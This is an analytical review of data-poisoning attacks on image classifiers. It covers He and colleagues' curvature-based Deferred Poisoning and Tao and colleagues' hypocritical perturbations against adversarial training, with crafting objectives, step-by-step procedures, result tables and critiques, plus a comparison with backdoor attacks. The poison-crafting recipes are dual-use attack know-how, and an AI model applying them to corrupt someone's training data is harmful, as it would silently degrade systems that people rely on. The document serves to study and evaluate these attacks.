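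Experiments also suggest that curvature affects robustness. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a curvature penalty to the training loss, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, while its clean accuracy fell to 81.2%. A poisoner who wants the opposite effect can't change the victim's training loss, so they have to alter the training images.

### How He and colleagues compute the poison

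The attacker in He and colleagues' scenario can alter the whole training set but knows nothing about the victim's network and does not interfere with its training. The attacker looks for a change δ to each image, within the poison budget ε, and for crafting-model weights θ that together solve

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\ \big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-Q(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

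The first term keeps the loss low on clean images, so the model performs normally on them. The second keeps it low on the poisoned images, so training converges as usual. The third, *Q* = tr(*H*ᵀ*H*), measures curvature as the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian at the poisoned image. It has a minus sign because the attacker wants the curvature to be large.

He and colleagues split the problem into two steps and alternate between them, starting with no change to the images.

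1. They train the crafting model for one pass through the data, lowering its loss on the clean images and on the current poisoned images together.
2. They freeze the crafting model and make several passes over the images, adjusting each δ to lower the loss on the poisoned image and raise *Q*.

The training step leaves out *Q* because no victim would train for curvature. The poison step moves each image to where the current crafting model already has high curvature. He et al. expect the next round of training to produce a model with high curvature around every image, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. They rely on experiments to show that a victim trained on the finished images also becomes fragile.

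#### The bound on the loss

To justify the curvature term, He and colleagues assume that the loss is strictly convex near each image, meaning that it bends upwards in every direction. Then, for a small change *h*,

$$g^{\top}h+\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2}\|h\|_2^2\ \le\ \ell(x+h)-\ell(x)\ \le\ g^{\top}h+\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{2}\|h\|_2^2$$

where σₘᵢₙ and σₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest singular values of *H*. (For a convex loss these are the curvatures in the flattest and the most sharply bent directions.) Raising σₘₐₓ widens the range of possible changes in the loss. It is awkward to maximise directly, so He and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it:

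$$\sigma_{\max}\ \ge\ \Big[\tfrac1n\,\text{tr}(H^{\top}H)\Big]^{1/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of pixel values. The inequality holds because tr(*H*ᵀ*H*) is the sum of *n* squared singular values, none of which exceeds the square of the largest.

This argument is weaker than it may look, because a higher σₘₐₓ raises the upper bound on the loss increase but not the lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' upper bound on the distance to a wrong label gives better support. Curvature at one point may also be a poor guide to curvature nearby. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) relates robustness to the largest curvature anywhere in a ball around the input, which He and colleagues' term does not measure.

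Strict convexity is doubtful too. Networks such as VGG16 and ResNet are built largely from ReLU units, which make the class scores piecewise linear in the pixels. Within one linear piece, the usual loss never curves downward, but with ten classes it can curve upward in at most nine of the 3,072 independent directions. It is flat in the rest, so σₘᵢₙ is zero. Even a small change to an image probably crosses into other pieces, and the loss need not be convex across pieces. Without convexity, tr(*H*ᵀ*H*) no longer distinguishes upward from downward curvature, because squaring removes the sign.

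The term may still do roughly what the attacker wants. Take two classes and a single linear piece, and let *w* be the gradient of the true class's lead *s* over the other class. If the network gives the true class probability *p*, then

$$H=p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{distance to the boundary}=\frac{s}{\|w\|}$$

If the attacker doubles the length of *w* without changing the lead, the network's confidence and loss stay the same, but the curvature quadruples and the distance to a wrong label halves. An attacker could also raise the curvature by moving the image somewhere the network is less confident, since *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, but the second term of the objective discourages this.

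#### The shortcut

Computing the full Hessian took He and colleagues about 8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card. At that rate, one pass over the 50,000 training images, taken one at a time, would last more than four and a half days. They avoid the full matrix by choosing a direction *v* of length 1 and computing only the product *Hv*, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves in that direction. Standard software can compute the product without ever forming *H*. Because

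$$\|Hv\|_2^2\ \le\ \text{tr}(H^{\top}H)$$

the attacker can push up the left-hand side instead of the right. The time falls to about 0.008 seconds, or roughly seven minutes for the same pass.

He and colleagues call this lower bound tight, but its tightness depends on the direction *v*. For a random *v*, the left-hand side averages 1/3,072 of the right-hand side on CIFAR-10. A constant factor does little harm to an optimisation, but any single direction could miss most of the curvature. To reduce curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked directions in which it was already known to be high, because only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large.

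### Results with small adversarial changes

He and colleagues computed the poison with a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained several architectures on the poisoned images. Their CIFAR-10 and SVHN results below use a poison budget of 3/255, less than half the usual 8/255. Each cell shows the figure for training on clean data, then for training on poisoned data.

| Image set | Network | Clean accuracy | Smallest DeepFool change | Smallest PGD change |
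|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 74% → 73% | 0.24% → 0.08% | 0.48% → 0.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28% → 0.09% | 0.50% → 0.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 73% → 72% | 0.23% → 0.07% | 0.49% → 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19% → 0.32% | 0.94% → 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 1.24% → 0.39% | 1.01% → 0.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 78% → 73% | 1.21% → 0.45% | 1.48% → 0.62% |
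| SVHN | VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 5.39% → 1.10% | 1.98% → 0.93% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94% → 89% | 2.57% → 1.24% | 1.73% → 1.03% |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 92% → 88% | 2.48% → 1.16% | 1.59% → 0.97% |

Every network became more fragile on both measures. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the change DeepFool needed to fool the network shrank from 1.19% to 0.32% of the image's vector length. If pixel values are typically half the maximum, that is a drop from about 1.5 brightness steps per value to 0.4. The poison also worked on architectures other than the one used to craft it, which matters because the attacker is assumed not to know what the victim will train.

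Lower clean accuracy could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no change, so it would count as zero and lower the average. If the VGG16 network had lost 14 points of clean accuracy and its other images had stayed as robust as before, the average would have fallen from 1.19% to about 1.00%.

The Tiny-ImageNet results are the cleanest, since accuracy hardly moved, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. The change needed to fool the network fell by about two thirds when measured with DeepFool, but by only 12% to 16% with PGD. One possible reason is that the PGD search never tested a change below one brightness step, which is 0.39% of the full range. All three PGD figures for the poisoned networks lie just above that value. Unpoisoned networks can also be fragile. *DeepFool* reported in 2015 that changes a thousand times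 smaller than the image were enough to fool the best networks of the day.

He and colleagues also measured accuracy at a test budget of 1/255. They compared their poison with error-minimising noise, the accuracy poison that lowers the training loss, giving both a budget of 3/255. The CW column refers to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises the gap between class scores.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Poison | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
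|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 89% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| VGG16 | error-minimising noise | 87% | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| VGG16 | Deferred Poisoning | 75% | 14% | 21% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | none | 81% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | error-minimising noise | 77% | 55% | 60% | 56% |
| ResNet-18 | Deferred Poisoning | 76% | 24% | 32% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 78% | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | error-minimising noise | 76% | 55% | 60% | 56% |
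| ResNet-50 | Deferred Poisoning | 73% | 29% | 37% | 29% |

Poisoning reduced the VGG16 network's accuracy under PGD from 71% to 21%. Of the images each network classified correctly without the attack, the clean network still classified about 80% correctly under PGD, and the poisoned network about 28%. Error-minimising noise of the same size had little effect on either clean or robust accuracy, so small changes to training images do not generally make a network this fragile.

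A larger poison budget did not always do more harm. When He and colleagues raised it from 3/255 to 8/255, the VGG16 network's clean accuracy fell further, from 75% to 67%, but its accuracy under PGD rose from 21% to 28%. Both ResNets, however, became less robust as the budget grew. The smallest of the three budgets they tried seems best for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

#### An odd pattern in the attacks

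PGD does less damage than FGSM in every row of that table, although repeated steps within the same limit should do at least as much damage as one. The step size or the number of steps was probably badly suited to a limit as small as 1/255. If so, the PGD figures are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the FGSM and CW figures are better guides. Robust accuracy drops sharply under all three attacks, so the basic finding holds, but He and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which would have given more reliable figures.

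The pattern also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, in which the poison raises the curvature of the loss. A one-step attack such as FGSM works best when the loss is nearly linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that repeated steps, which PGD uses, gained much more on ordinary, highly curved networks than on adversarially trained ones. PGD's advantage over FGSM should therefore grow with poisoning, but it shrank when measured by the smallest change each attack needed. On the clean VGG16 network, FGSM needed a change of 1.86% and PGD needed 0.94%, about half as much. On the poisoned network, they needed 0.58% and 0.50%. This does not refute the account, because very small changes leave less room for the loss to bend, and a lower limit on the PGD search would also reduce PGD's measured advantage.

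### Results with random noise

Random noise is in some ways a more direct test of curvature than an adversarial attack. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation *s* in each pixel value, the slope term averages out, and the expected rise in the loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x+h)-\ell(x)]\ \approx\ \tfrac12\,s^2\,\text{tr}(H)$$

The trace tr(*H*) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If no curvature is negative, the trace is at least as large as the square root of tr(*H*ᵀ*H*), so a poison that raises *Q* far enough also makes random noise more harmful. If some curvatures are negative, they can cancel the positive ones in the sum.

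He et al. added 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise to one image and recorded how much the loss rose each time. For a clean network, most of the increases were between 0 and 2, and for a poisoned one they ranged from 0 to 8. When they then added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the clean VGG16 network's accuracy fell 9 points, from 89% to 80%, and the poisoned one's fell 30 points, from 75% to 45%. A ResNet-18 lost 21 points without poisoning and 35 with it.

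Other kinds of noise gave broadly similar results. Rayleigh noise, which has a skewed distribution, lowered the VGG16 network's accuracy by 7 points without poison and 31 with it. For a ResNet-50 under Poisson noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in low light, the losses were 17 and 23 points, a much smaller difference. He and colleagues do not give the strength of any of these noises, so it is hard to tell how poor a real camera image would have to be to have the same effect. They suggest that a poisoned road-sign classifier might misread a speed limit as a stop sign in fog or rain, but they did not test photographs taken in bad weather.

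These noise results may matter more in practice than the adversarial ones. An attacker who can alter test images by 8/255 already defeats an ordinary network without any poison, so poisoning only lets the attacker succeed with fainter changes. Noise can occur without an attacker at test time, and a 30-point drop in accuracy under noise that lowers a clean network's accuracy by 9 points would be a new failure.

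### Comparison with backdoors

A backdoored network also passes ordinary tests, so He and colleagues checked whether backdoors make a network more fragile in general. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under each of several attacks. BadNet uses a fixed trigger pattern, the input-aware attack varies the trigger from image to image, LC keeps the poisoned examples correctly labeled, and WaNet warps the image slightly. SAPA, from *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, is designed to work despite differences in how the victim trains. An attack's success rate is how often the network gives an image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label.

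| Attack | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Smallest FGSM change | Smallest DeepFool change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89% | – | 1.86% | 1.19% |
| BadNet | 83% | 95% | 1.51% | 0.80% |
| Input-aware | 84% | 87% | 1.57% | 0.92% |
| LC | 85% | 90% | 1.41% | 0.74% |
| WaNet | 84% | 58% | 2.29% | 0.64% |
| SAPA | 87% | 77% | 1.34% | 1.01% |
| Deferred Poisoning | 75% | – | 0.58% | 0.32% |

He and colleagues conclude that backdoors do not make the network more vulnerable, but their own figures show a milder version of the same harm. All five of the other attacks reduced the DeepFool change, and WaNet nearly halved it, although it also raised the FGSM figure. Deferred Poisoning had by far the largest effect on both measures. It also reduced clean accuracy the most, which would be a serious drawback for an attacker who could use a backdoor instead. However, a generally fragile network fails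 without a trigger, whether an attacker or noise changes the input.

### Does the poisoned network perform normally?

He and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned networks as almost equally accurate, which is fair for Tiny-ImageNet, where the difference is at most one point. On SVHN the poisoned networks lost 4 to 7 points, and on CIFAR-10 the two ResNets lost 5 each. VGG16's error rate on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, from 11% to 25%, which a developer who knew the usual accuracy on that dataset would notice at once.

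The loss of clean accuracy may come from how He and colleagues craft the poison. In the first of the two alternating steps, the crafting model trains on clean and poisoned images together, and the clean images keep its clean accuracy high. The victim trains only on the poisoned images, so it has no clean images to keep its accuracy high. They hope the victim will converge to a similar solution anyway. It apparently does on Tiny-ImageNet and, to a lesser extent, on CIFAR-10. The poison's effect on accuracy may also depend on details of the victim's training that they did not vary.

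For comparison, the hypocritical perturbations that Tao and colleagues designed against adversarial training reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.23% to 75.92%. Tao and colleagues used the larger budget of 8/255 and were not trying to preserve accuracy under ordinary training. At that budget, Deferred Poisoning reduced the accuracy of He and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 81% to 70%.

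Another problem is that the networks tested by He and colleagues were inaccurate even without poisoning. Their unpoisoned ResNet-18 reached 81% on CIFAR-10, while the same architecture reached 94% to 95% in separate papers by Tao, Huang and Moosavi-Dezfooli and their colleagues. Their larger ResNet-50 reached only 78%. These networks were probably undertrained, or trained without the usual random crops and flips. The poison might affect a well-trained network more strongly, or better training might remove some of its effect. Augmentation and adversarial training only partly reduced the fragility, but those tests started from the same 81% network, so they do not show how a well-trained one would respond.

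### Is curvature the cause?

The comparison with error-minimising noise is the best evidence that the curvature term, *Q*, matters. Without *Q*, the second alternating step would only lower the loss on the poisoned images, as error-minimising noise does. At a budget of 3/255, a VGG16 network had 68% accuracy under PGD when poisoned with error-minimising noise and 21% when poisoned with Deferred Poisoning. The two methods differ in other ways, including how they train the crafting model, so a cleaner test would run He and colleagues' procedure with and without *Q*. He and colleagues don't report that test or any measurement of curvature in the victim networks.

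But in one of their results, a poison with no curvature term also made an ordinary network much more fragile. At a poison budget of 5/255, error-minimising noise left a ResNet-18 with 66% clean accuracy and 31% under PGD at 1/255. That 35-point gap compares with 16 points for the clean network and 45 for Deferred Poisoning at the same budget. The same noise hardly widened the gap for a ResNet-50.

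He and colleagues have released their code, but no other group appears to have published a replication or a critique as of December 2026. Two related papers study curvature and poisoning more generally, though neither tests Deferred Poisoning. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) find that poisoning can leave a recognisable pattern in the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input, and they propose using it for diagnosis. Their theory covers linear regression. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses poison made of many near-identical examples with wrong labels and finds that it can be highly effective while the input curvature stays low, so low curvature around the inputs would not show that a training set is clean.

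## How can poison that makes images easier to classify weaken adversarial training?

Adversarially trained networks, unlike ordinary ones, have some robustness at the usual test budget, which poison can reduce. The four accuracy poisons that Tao and colleagues compared in 2022 lowered it by at most about two points. *Hypocritical perturbations*, small changes that make each training image easier to classify correctly, lowered it by more than eleven points within the same poison budget, while clean accuracy rose.

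### From test images to training images

In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), Tao, Feng and colleagues first studied such changes in test images. They defined a hypocritical example as an input that a classifier mislabels in its original form but labels correctly after a change of at most ε. The attacker finds one by running PGD with the sign reversed, as when crafting error-minimising noise.

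They were concerned that someone could make a poor model pass inspection by altering the images on which a developer checks it before deployment. In one of their scenarios, an attacker disguised as a road cleaner alters a stop sign on a route where autonomous cars must qualify for a permit. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels correctly classified 9.8% of clean test images and 100.0% of hypocritically altered ones. The alterations raised the accuracy of a small, untrained network with random weights from 8.56% to 99.56%.

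In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao and colleagues tested the same kind of change to training images as one of several poisons aimed at accuracy. They crafted it with an ordinarily trained model and a poison budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a ResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 61.35%, compared with 94.62% on clean data. Adversarial training on the altered images gave 86.74%, slightly better than the 85.18% it gave on clean data.

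The defence succeeded on clean accuracy, but the extra 1.6 points could also have been a sign of lost robustness. In the same paper, Tao and colleagues noticed that poisons differed in their effects on robust accuracy and recommended further study, which they carried out in their 2022 paper.

### Crafting the poison

For every training image *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ, the attacker looks for the change *p*ᵢ that solves

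$$\min_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(f_{\text{craft}}(x_i+p_i),y_i)$$

where *f*꜀ᵣₐ𝒻ₜ is the crafting model. On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues do this in two steps.

1. They adversarially train a ResNet-18 on clean images for ten passes with a training budget of only 2/255. The result is a slightly robust crafting model.
2. They freeze that model and run 100 PGD steps of 0.8/255 on each training image, lowering the loss on the true label and keeping the total change within 8/255.

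The whole process took about 36 minutes when they timed it.

Error-minimising noise has the same objective, but it is crafted with a model that has had no adversarial training, and it did not reduce the victim's AutoAttack accuracy. So lowering the loss on the training images is not enough to damage robustness, and the choice of crafting model matters a great deal.

### A worked example

The toy model, with one strong feature (mean 1) and 300 weak ones (mean 0.1), all with noise of standard deviation 1/3, shows how poison that makes images easier to classify can weaken adversarial training. Suppose the poison, training and test budgets are all 0.2.

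A linear classifier gives each feature a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results, so the worst change lowers its score for the true label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the features have means μᵢ in the direction of the label, robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

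The ordinary classifier, with weights of 1 and 0.1, has an average score of 4 on clean data. The worst change lowers that average by 6.2, to −2.2. The standard deviation is 0.67, so robust accuracy is about 0.05%. (Tao and colleagues give a simpler upper bound of 0.13%, which ignores the attack on the strong feature.) The robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, has a robust accuracy of about 99.2%.

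Adversarial training on clean data finds the robust classifier, which gives zero weight to a weak feature with mean 0.1 because an attacker who can move the feature by 0.2 can flip the sign of its mean.

The hypocritical poison moves every feature by 0.2 *towards* the label. The strong mean becomes 1.2 and the weak means become 0.3. Adversarial training still moves each feature by 0.2 in the harmful direction, but that now only undoes the poison:

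$$\sum_i w_i(\mu_i+\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\sum_i w_i=\sum_i w_i\mu_i\qquad\text{for weights } w_i\ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the average score on clean data with no attack. Adversarial training on the poisoned data therefore solves the same problem as ordinary training on clean data, and it produces the same classifier, which has a robust accuracy of 0.05%.

The opposite poison moves every feature by 0.2 against the label, which lowers the strong mean to 0.8 and each weak mean to −0.1. A positive weight on a weak feature is then harmful. A negative weight would help on the poisoned data, but not after training moves the feature by another 0.2. The best weight is again zero, so adversarial training finds the robust classifier.

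| Training data | Strong mean | Weak means | Strong feature after the worst change | Weak features after the worst change | Features the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | strong only |
| hypocritical poison | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | all |
| opposite poison | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | strong only |

The figures after the worst change are for a classifier that weights each feature in the direction in which that feature predicts the label in the training data.

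Here too, testing on held-out data from the poisoned collection would not reveal the problem. At a test budget of 0.2, the fragile classifier is wrong on about one in a billion poisoned examples, while the robust one is right on 99.87% of them, so the robust classifier looks slightly worse.

The model in *Better Safe Than Sorry* already had this weakness. Its attacker strengthens only the weak features, from 0.1 to 0.3 with the numbers used here. Adversarial training leaves means of 0.8 and 0.1, so the classifier still uses every feature, and its robust accuracy on clean data comes to about 0.01%. The 2021 theorem for this case was about clean accuracy, which stays high.

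### What the two theorems assume

Tao and colleagues prove both results for general values in their 2022 paper. Theorem 1 covers the opposite poison. If ε is at least η/2 and less than 1/2, the best linear classifier that adversarial training can find at budget ε is the robust one. Theorem 2 covers the hypocritical poison. At budget ε, the best linear classifier is the ordinary one, which uses all the features. If in addition ε = 2η, σ is at most 1/3 and there are at least 3/η² weak features, its robust accuracy is below 1%. (With η = 0.1, 3/η² is exactly 300.)

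Both theorems assume that the attacker shifts every training example, so they do not cover partly clean training sets. They also assume a linear classifier, independent Gaussian noise, and a developer who minimises the adversarial error rate exactly over the whole poisoned distribution, not over a finite sample. Finally, they require the training budget to equal the poison budget. A sufficiently larger training budget would make the weak features useless again.

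If the crafting model is the ordinary classifier with a logistic loss, the change that lowers the loss most moves every feature by ε towards the label, which is the shift in Theorem 2. The theorem therefore describes the attack itself, although only in a setting with two kinds of feature.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues poisoned every training image, then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images with a training budget of 8/255. The figures are averages over three runs.

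| Attack on the test images | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 82.17% | 88.07% | +5.90 |
| FGSM | 56.63% | 47.93% | −8.70 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.63% | 37.61% | −13.02 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 50.35% | 36.96% | −13.39 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 49.37% | 38.58% | −10.79 |
| AutoAttack | 46.99% | 35.44% | −11.55 |

Out of 10,000 test images, the poisoned network classified 590 more correctly than the clean network when the images were unaltered, but 1,155 fewer under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point between runs, which is too small to explain the drop. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, the clean network still classified 57% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 40% for the poisoned network.

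Tao and colleagues point out that a developer who sees better results on ordinary images may be more inclined to deploy the network. They did not require the poison to preserve clean accuracy. It increases because the weak features that the network keeps help it classify unaltered images.

In the earlier paper *Going Grayscale* (2021), Liu and colleagues modified error-minimising noise and concluded that adversarial training protects accuracy on both clean and attacked images. That conclusion does not hold for poison crafted with a slightly robust model.

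### Other image sets and networks

Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more image sets. For comparison, they used the same crafting model to make an adversarial poison, which raises the loss on the true label. This poison corresponds to the opposite shift in the toy model. In the table, "AA" means accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training at 8/255.

| Image set | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, hypocritical | AA, no poison | AA, adversarial | AA, hypocritical |
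|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 42.48% | 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 22.71% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 16.83% | 12.53% |

Across these datasets and CIFAR-10, the hypocritical poison removed between 23% and 32% of the robust accuracy that the network would have had without it, while clean accuracy rose every time.

The adversarial poison did less damage under AutoAttack, as the theory predicts, but on SVHN it still lowered robust accuracy by eight points. It also lowered clean accuracy from 93.95% to 87.50%, so most of the loss came from images the network misclassified even without an attack. The adversarial poison widened the gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy only from 43 to 45 points, while the hypocritical poison widened it to 61.

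The attacker does not need to know which architecture the victim will use. Tao and colleagues crafted the poison with a ResNet-18 and trained five other networks on it. Each cell shows the result after training on clean data, then after training on hypocritically poisoned data.

| Victim network, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.15% → 87.20% | 47.37% → 34.34% |
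| GoogLeNet | 83.03% → 87.61% | 50.67% → 37.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.08% → 88.04% | 49.92% → 37.58% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.83% → 87.04% | 48.51% → 35.58% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 85.81% → 89.14% | 53.91% → 41.07% |

Robust accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 12.3 to 13.6 points, and by 13.0 points for the ResNet-18 itself. This suggests that the poison strengthens patterns in the data that many networks use, rather than exploiting quirks of the model used to craft it.

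### Why the crafting model needs a little robustness

Earlier attackers usually crafted their poison with a normally trained network. Tao and colleagues instead tried crafting models that were adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. A budget of 2/255 reduced the victim's robust accuracy the most and was much more effective than no adversarial training. Other settings mattered less, and training the crafting model for anywhere from 10 to 80 epochs worked well.

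The idea comes from the toy model. Its ordinary classifier is not completely fragile, because a weak feature with mean 0.1 still indicates the correct class on average after a change of less than 0.1. An ordinarily trained neural network has hardly any such resistance, so a slightly robust network is a closer match to the toy model's classifier.

The toy model also suggests why a medium budget works best. Adversarial training cancels the poison and leaves a weak feature with its original strength. If the crafting model relies on very faint patterns, almost nothing remains for the victim to learn. If the crafting model is very robust, it mostly strengthens broad shapes that a robust classifier should use anyway. The most harmful patterns are between these extremes, strong enough to help on clean images but too weak to survive a change of 8/255. Tao and colleagues did not measure the strength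 of individual patterns, so this remains a plausible reading of the ablation.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) seems to conflict with their account. It argues that poison must contain *robust* features to harm adversarial training, because this training discards non-robust ones. In the supporting experiment, poison crafted with an adversarially trained model was effective, while poison crafted with an ordinarily trained model and the same budget of 32/255 was not.

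Much of the disagreement is about terminology, because whether a feature is robust depends on the data. In the toy example, a weak feature with mean 0.1 is non-robust on clean data at a perturbation budget of 0.2. The poison raises the mean to 0.3, which makes the feature robust in the training set. Adversarial training therefore keeps the feature, but it fails on clean test images, where its mean is still 0.1. Both papers agree that the model used to craft the poison should be somewhat robust. They differ on how large a perturbation budget the attacker needs (8/255 versus 32/255).

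Fowl and colleagues had also tried using adversarially trained models to craft poison, but the resulting attacks were not effective. Tao and colleagues attribute this to Fowl and colleagues' changing the images to raise the loss on the true label instead of lowering it.

### Did the network learn non-robust features?

Higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy are consistent with the victim having learned more non-robust features. Tao and colleagues tested this explanation more directly, using an earlier method by Ilyas and others.

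The researchers started with clean CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they picked a class at random, made a small change that pushed the victim network's prediction towards that class, and relabelled the image as that class. A picture of a ship might then contain faint patterns that the network associates with dogs, and be labelled "dog". To a person, nearly all the new labels are wrong. A new network trained on this set can do well on clean test images only if the faint patterns also predict the class in ordinary images.

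The fresh network reached 27.46% clean accuracy when the patterns came from a network trained on clean data, and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned network. Guessing would give about 10%. The poisoned network evidently depended on many more patterns that are useful on ordinary images and easy for an attacker to insert.

This is good evidence about what the poisoned network uses, but weaker evidence about how the poison caused that reliance. If small changes can steer a network more easily, it would probably produce a more informative set of altered images, whatever made it fragile. The test does not check whether the patterns it extracted are the ones the poison strengthened.

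### The same poison under ordinary training

Under ordinary training, the same poison lowers a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 18 points instead of raising it. This is probably because the network relies on the strengthened patterns, which are weaker in clean test images. Adversarial training offsets much of the patterns' extra strength.

The toy example does not reproduce this loss. With means of 1.2 and 0.3, ordinary training would give the weak features too much weight, but the resulting classifier would still be nearly perfect on clean data. Tao and colleagues' 2021 paper plots a noisier case, with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, in which strengthening the weak features does reduce clean accuracy. That loss works out to at most about 3.5 points, however many weak features there are, compared with 18 points on CIFAR-10.

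The poison is therefore well hidden only from a developer who uses adversarial training alone. A developer with trusted, clean test images could also train an ordinary network, which takes much less compute, and would notice that its accuracy on a familiar dataset was 18 points lower than expected.

### How far the linear model explains deep networks

The theory correctly predicts the direction of every main result. Hypocritical poison raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy on four image datasets and with six architectures, and it widened the gap between the two accuracies far more than adversarial poison did.

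The worked example greatly overstates the size of the effect. Its robust accuracy falls from 99.2% to almost zero, while real networks lost about a quarter to a third of their robust accuracy. The example has only two kinds of feature, and the attacker can strengthen every weak one by the full budget. In a real image, patterns overlap in the same pixels and vary in strength, so a single change of 8/255 per pixel cannot strengthen all of them at once. The crafting model's weak patterns also may not exactly match those the victim would learn.

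In effect, the poison cancels part of the training budget. If so, a poisoned network should resemble one adversarially trained with a smaller budget, and its clean accuracy is consistent with that. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 at several budgets and found that clean accuracy rose from 85.10% to 89.77% as the budget fell from 8/255 to 4/255. Tao and colleagues' poison raised clean accuracy by a similar amount, 5.9 points. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training settings.

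Zhu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with linear explanations of poisoning in general. Some researchers attribute the success of accuracy poisons to simple patterns that let a linear classifier separate the classes. But Zhu and colleagues found that a poison can have almost no effect on a shallow classifier and still greatly reduce the accuracy of a deep one. Linear classifiers trained on several accuracy poisons kept clean accuracy above 30%, while deep networks could fall to about 10%. A two-layer network trained on Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison scored 55.78%, compared with 56.15% when trained on clean data, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 11.21%. These results concern accuracy poisons and ordinary training, and do not contradict Theorem 2.

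Tao and colleagues study only linear classifiers because the non-linear case is very difficult even on Gaussian data. A proof for deep networks would need to account for non-linear features and for the fact that adversarial training only approximately finds the worst change to each input.

### Tests by other researchers

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, tested hypocritical perturbations as part of a study of generalisation. On CIFAR-10, they used a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, which is easier for the attacker than equal budgets. On CIFAR-100, they kept the training budget at 4/255, and robust test accuracy fell as they increased the poison budget.

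They focused on the robust generalisation gap, which is the adversarial risk on new data minus the adversarial risk on the training set. They altered the test images in the same way as the training images, to see how well the network generalises within the poisoned distribution. Stronger poison narrowed this gap. A narrow gap normally means that robustness learned on the training images carries over to new ones, but here it means that the strengthened patterns carry over to other poisoned images. Similarly, the fragile classifier in the toy example looks almost perfect on held-out poisoned data.

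Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap that depends on the data distribution through quantities such as the network's final adversarial risk. Poison that makes the data easier to classify lowers that risk and therefore the bound. Reducing the upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, but the two moved together in their experiments.

### Other attacks with equal budgets

Many attacks on adversarial training give the attacker a larger perturbation budget than the defender. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023), for example, describes a targeted attack that makes changes of up to 16/255 while the defender trains with a budget of 2/255. At equal budgets, the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which is meant to reduce clean accuracy after adversarial training, comes closest to matching hypocritical perturbations.

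Tao and colleagues ran that paper's code and measured its effect on robustness. To make the comparison fair, they added a step that averages the gradient used to craft the poison over random transformations of each image, as the rival method does.

| Poison on CIFAR-10, all budgets 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| robust error-minimising noise | 85.63% | 35.40% | 33.09% |
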